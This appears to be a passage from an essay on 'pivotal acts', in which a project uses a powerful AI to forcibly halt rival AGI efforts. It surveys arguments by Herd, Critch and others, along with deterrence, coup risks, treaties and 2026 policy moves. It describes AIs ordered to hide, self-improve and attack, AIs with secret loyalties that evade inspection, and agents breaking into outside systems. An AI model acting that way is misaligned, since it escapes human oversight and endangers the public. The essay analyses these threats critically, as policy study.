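Once the recipients have checked the code as well as they can and think it will probably work, they still have to decide whether they are entitled to run it. In Mayer's exercise, one applicant decides for everyone in secret, because Morphism's rule forbids telling anybody about the computer. In a real project, other people would probably find out and might try to stop it.

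### If nobody stops the others

In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, alignment researcher Seth Herd gives the main reason for acting first. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because the people who run AI projects like power. He also expects progress to be gradual, so the first owners won't have an AGI that can disable every rival project cleanly. They would have to rely on sabotage and surveillance, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. If they hesitate, other groups will build AGIs too.

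Any of these owners could then order an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack before somebody else does. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although everyone would do better if nobody did. Players can punish a betrayal when the game is repeated, but here nobody would be able to punish the first successful attack. The attacker is also likely to be among the worst of the owners, because decent people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction.

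The danger grows quickly with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance a year of launching an attack that nobody can stop. With N owners, the chance of getting through T years without one is

0.999^(N × T).

| Owners | No attack in 10 years | No attack in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | Practically 0% |

Nine is the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and Herd takes some comfort from their record.

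A commenter saw a contradiction in saying that the first attack wins but a pivotal act is too hard, since an attacker who couldn't perform a pivotal act couldn't stop somebody else from building another AGI. Herd agreed that an attack and a pivotal act need the same abilities, but he worried that good people would put off using them until the act had become bloodier or somebody worse did it. He later decided that the first groups to control an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits of their AGI.

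The argument depends on attackers having the advantage. Someone who disagreed with it in another discussion expected governments and large companies to stay well ahead of individuals. They could then contain a dangerous AI after somebody built it, by cutting off its resources and exposing its plans. That might work against a student with a stolen model, but it would help much less if one of the governments were the attacker.

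### What the intention does to a project

In 2022, Andrew Critch accepted most of the premises of the argument for a pivotal act, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. But he didn't think it followed that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others by force. He argued that the company would probably develop other surprising abilities long before it could do that. It could show these to influential people with no stake in the company, who could help bring about regulation.

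Critch's main point is that planning a pivotal act does harm even if no one carries it out. A company that means to attack its neighbours will find it hard to cooperate with them. It has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and as it grows, they will know and trust each other less. In the second of his two posts on the subject, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the head of such a company would have to wonder whether an employee might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it for their own idea of the greater good.

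Staff also change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and hurry to finish first. If the company does build something powerful, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. Both effects increase the risk that the plan was supposed to remove.

Critch thought humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers shouldn't build or control them. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought developers should, and many more who joked about it in a way that left him unsure whether they meant it. He was relieved that the leading companies didn't seem to agree with them.

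### The replies

John Wentworth, who also doubts that people can outsource alignment research, replied with an example from biology. Gain-of-function research makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists have shown that this research is dangerous, and people have ideas for regulating it, yet the world hasn't banned it. A virus is also much easier to understand than a misaligned AI, and far less money depends on gain-of-function research than on AI. Wentworth saw no reason to expect governments to do better with AI.

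Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act and ignoring the years of preparation for it. Wentworth replied that the preparation could do all the harm Critch described and still be worthwhile if it made preventing extinction more likely. He thought a project acting alone was more likely to succeed by several orders of magnitude. He was right that Critch had listed the harms of one approach without comparing it with the other, but he gave no calculation for this estimate. Another commenter thought the opposite was true, arguing that every government would treat the project as an enemy. The project would then need an AI that could defeat all their armed forces and run the world well enough to prevent a collapse, which might well be harder than persuading governments.

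The commenter who compared AI safety to a nuclear power station distrusted heroic plans in general. A defender of pivotal acts replied that following a rule like "heroism rarely works" leads to the same decision in every situation, including the rare one where that decision is wrong, so people have to look at the details of AGI to find out whether it is an exception. The commenter agreed that heroism sometimes works, and said that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely, but maintained that most safety comes from other measures. The rule is therefore a reason to ask for good evidence before acting alone, but not a reason to refuse to act regardless of the evidence.

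Another defender compared the project to a fire brigade, which doesn't hold a vote while a building burns. The comparison is fair about urgency, but the public already knows the fire brigade, pays for it and can dismiss its chief. A closer comparison would be strangers with a chemical they say will put out every fire on Earth.

One commenter made the more modest suggestion that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to perform one should. This norm wouldn't make good teams race each other, since each would be happy for another to succeed. The commenter worried more that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI. CCS doesn't fit the suggestion, because its whole purpose is to obtain the AI for a pivotal act.

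### Sharing the work among institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch still thinks humanity has to make a large change of direction, but he wants many institutions to carry it out in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere become much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, paid for and installed parts of it in their own territory.

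Critch expects this to be safer than acting alone, because the world changes a piece at a time and nobody has to fear a sudden attack. He also expects it to be easier, though he doesn't claim it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen melting all the GPUs as his example to be honest about how frightening such plans are. Others wondered what the network would do if it was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China, or if the alarm was false. One commenter thought that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a clever enough AI could hack it.

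A treaty could answer some of these questions in advance, for instance by letting each country operate the devices on its own soil. A company acting alone would have to answer the same questions by itself. One commenter described the choice as a trade-off in which a group with unlimited technical ability needs no political support, and one with unlimited political power needs no special technology, but any realistic plan needs some of each. Critch liked this description. Morphism's exercise is close to the extreme of unlimited technical ability.

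### How a rival government would read the plan

A government might learn from its spies that a foreign project intends to stop all other AI work. The project says it wants only to prevent extinction, but an AI that can find and disable every AGI project in a country can probably disable the country's armed forces too, and the government cannot know what the operators will ask it to do next.

Suppose it gives the project a 50% chance of working and counts losing its independence as 100 units of harm. Let *q* be the chance that a successful project would take that independence away. If the government waits, its expected loss is 50q. Suppose sabotage would stop the project 60% of the time, with a 10% chance of starting a war that costs 150 units. The expected loss is then

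0.4 × 50q + 0.1 × 150 = 20q + 15.

The government does better by attacking if *q* is above 50%. The project's best defence is therefore to convince its rivals that it is harmless to them. The recipients of the civilisation's message would find this very hard, because they would only partly understand the AI and nobody could question its makers, who would be inside a simulation.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this kind of sabotage. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. In their theory, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, so no state has much to gain by trying. They wanted states to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing which responses to expect and by keeping data centres away from cities.

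Critics, including researchers at the American policy institute RAND, doubted that this would work like nuclear deterrence. A country knows when a nuclear bomb has exploded on its territory, but it may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence when even the laboratory's own staff disagree. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, and the threat of sabotage encourages states to hide their projects or finish them quickly. If the critics are right, a project like CCS would create a danger of war even though its rivals would be unlikely to stop it in time.

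States could also respond to an attack that nobody ordered. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if a similar incident involved American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it wasn't deliberate. A government that already knew of a plan to shut down its AI projects would be even harder to reassure.

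In Mayer's exercise, secrecy protects the applicant from all this, because people can't sabotage a computer they don't know about, but it also prevents anyone else from objecting.

### The people who hold the off switch

The other danger is to the public, including people in the project's own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do those jobs and might obey every order. Davidson and his colleagues worry in particular about AIs that are openly loyal to one leader, AIs with secret loyalties that inspections don't detect, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

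An AI built for a pivotal act would come close to having all three properties: it would have to obey its operators and resist everyone else, the recipients might be unable to check its real loyalties, and by design no one else would have anything like it. Even if the operators were decent people with a good plan, they could change the plan once the act had succeeded, and nobody could remove them.

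Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the strongest systems. People who worry more about misalignment can object that wider access worsens Herd's problem, since every new owner is another possible attacker. They can also argue that a coup, unlike extinction, leaves people alive and might one day be reversed. That is a reason to accept some risk of a coup, but not to ignore it, because a dictator whose AI army never disobeys might stay in power for a very long time.

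### Stopping AGI by treaty

MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, published an alternative in November 2025 that is much less vague than Critch's immune system. It is a draft international agreement to prevent people from building superintelligence too soon. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Members would gather AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor, except for clusters no more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. They would also restrict research that would make training more efficient, and could in the end use force against a country that refused to stop.

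The limit is about 500 times lower than the estimate for Grok 4. The chip exception is reasonably consistent with this limit. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

The ban on research is necessary because, if algorithms improved threefold a year, a run within the limit could match Grok 4 after ln(500)/ln(3), or about 5.7 years. The ban is harder to enforce than the limit because inspectors can count chips, but somebody can make an algorithm more efficient at home.

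Such a treaty could meet the test of lasting prevention if both countries joined and kept enforcing it. They could also end it together once people knew how to build an aligned AI. No government has adopted it, and it would rely on surveillance and ultimately on armies. But unlike with a company's pivotal act, the states using force would have agreed on the rules in public, and other states would know in advance what could get them attacked.

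### Companies and lawmakers in 2026

The proposals that governments and companies discussed in late 2026 were mostly much weaker. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits with help from their governments, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states such as China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if people used it to improve alignment. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China to stop it overtaking the United States.

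Later that month six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Amodei went further in November. He proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Since mid-October it has also given six METR researchers access similar to that of employees, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027.

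The total delay from such waits depends on how many generations of models remain. Suppose a company takes four months to develop each model and is six models, or 24 months, away from one that could take over the world. Waiting 14 days after each model would add less than three months. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is about what Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay could be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

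This provides useful time but not lasting prevention, and Amodei doesn't claim that it does more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Some lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the American bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes a permanent ban, a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency has written its rules, and up to 20 years in prison for violators. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other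 countries.

The bill would make CCS a crime in the United States. It covers any AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The AI in the civilisation's message would meet both definitions. An accurate emulation of a researcher might also meet the first, although the bill's sponsors were probably thinking of language models. The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, which would be terrible if that included Soares's copy.

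Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress that month, but Stanton (2026) expects the White House to be unreceptive in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto by President Trump.

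### The United States and China

A ban in one country leaves every other country free to continue, so the relationship between the United States and China matters most. In September they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel still wasn't working by mid-November and that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

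The same article describes a declaration by the United States and nine other countries on protecting the supply chain for AI. China replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. The declaration could help a future treaty keep track of chips, but its signatories don't include Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which makes machines essential for producing them.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when they would apply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement from the talks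 included this second agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The talks could still reduce the risk of war after an accident, but so far they don't limit what either country may build.

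| Proposal | What it binds | Who checks | Would it prevent AGI for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training, chips and research in member states | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Possibly, if the United States and China joined |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developers in the United States | A new federal agency | Only there, and only until Congress repealed it |
| Amodei's proposed law | Developers of the most advanced AI | Government, auditors and embedded evaluators | No, it is meant to slow progress |
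| Anthropic's own steps | Anthropic | Six METR researchers | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors | No |
| US–China agreements | No limits on development yet | Nobody yet | No |

On this evidence, Wentworth was right to doubt that governments would quickly agree to stop dangerous AI. Still, hardly any politician was discussing a ban on superintelligence in 2022, whereas by late 2026 there was a bill in Congress and the two leading countries were at least talking. Critch predicted that demonstrations of what AI can do would bring in outside help, and to some extent they have.

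### Sharing the decision

The recipients could offer the code to governments instead of running it themselves. Giving it to one government would make that government enormously powerful, and giving copies to several would create several possible attackers. The recipients could instead encrypt the code and divide the key among five governments, so that a set number must agree before anyone can use it.

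Suppose each government has a 70% chance of approving a good plan and a 5% chance of approving an abuse of power, and they decide independently.

| Who has to agree | A good plan goes ahead | An abuse goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen government | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 23% |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.1% |
| All five | 17% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five governments to agree is better on both counts than trusting one. The advantage would be smaller in practice because governments don't decide independently. Allies influence each other and may share the same mistaken intelligence. Once three governments had unlocked the code, one of them might steal a copy.

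The second row shows what happens when several groups can each act alone. If five well-meaning teams can each run a dangerous AI, the team that runs it will tend to be the one that most underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

The fire brigade argument is right that consultation takes time. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody else builds an AGI that kills everyone, and a 30% chance that running the civilisation's code would be a disaster. Running it immediately gives a 70% chance of a good result. If six months of consultation and outside checks halved the risk from the code, the chance would rise to about 76%. If the same process took a year, the chance would fall to 68%, slightly worse than running the code immediately.

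The answer is therefore sensitive to figures that the recipients would have to guess. They would be poor judges of these figures after so much work on the plan, which is a good reason to let people outside the project make the estimates, even if the recipients think they have only a few months.
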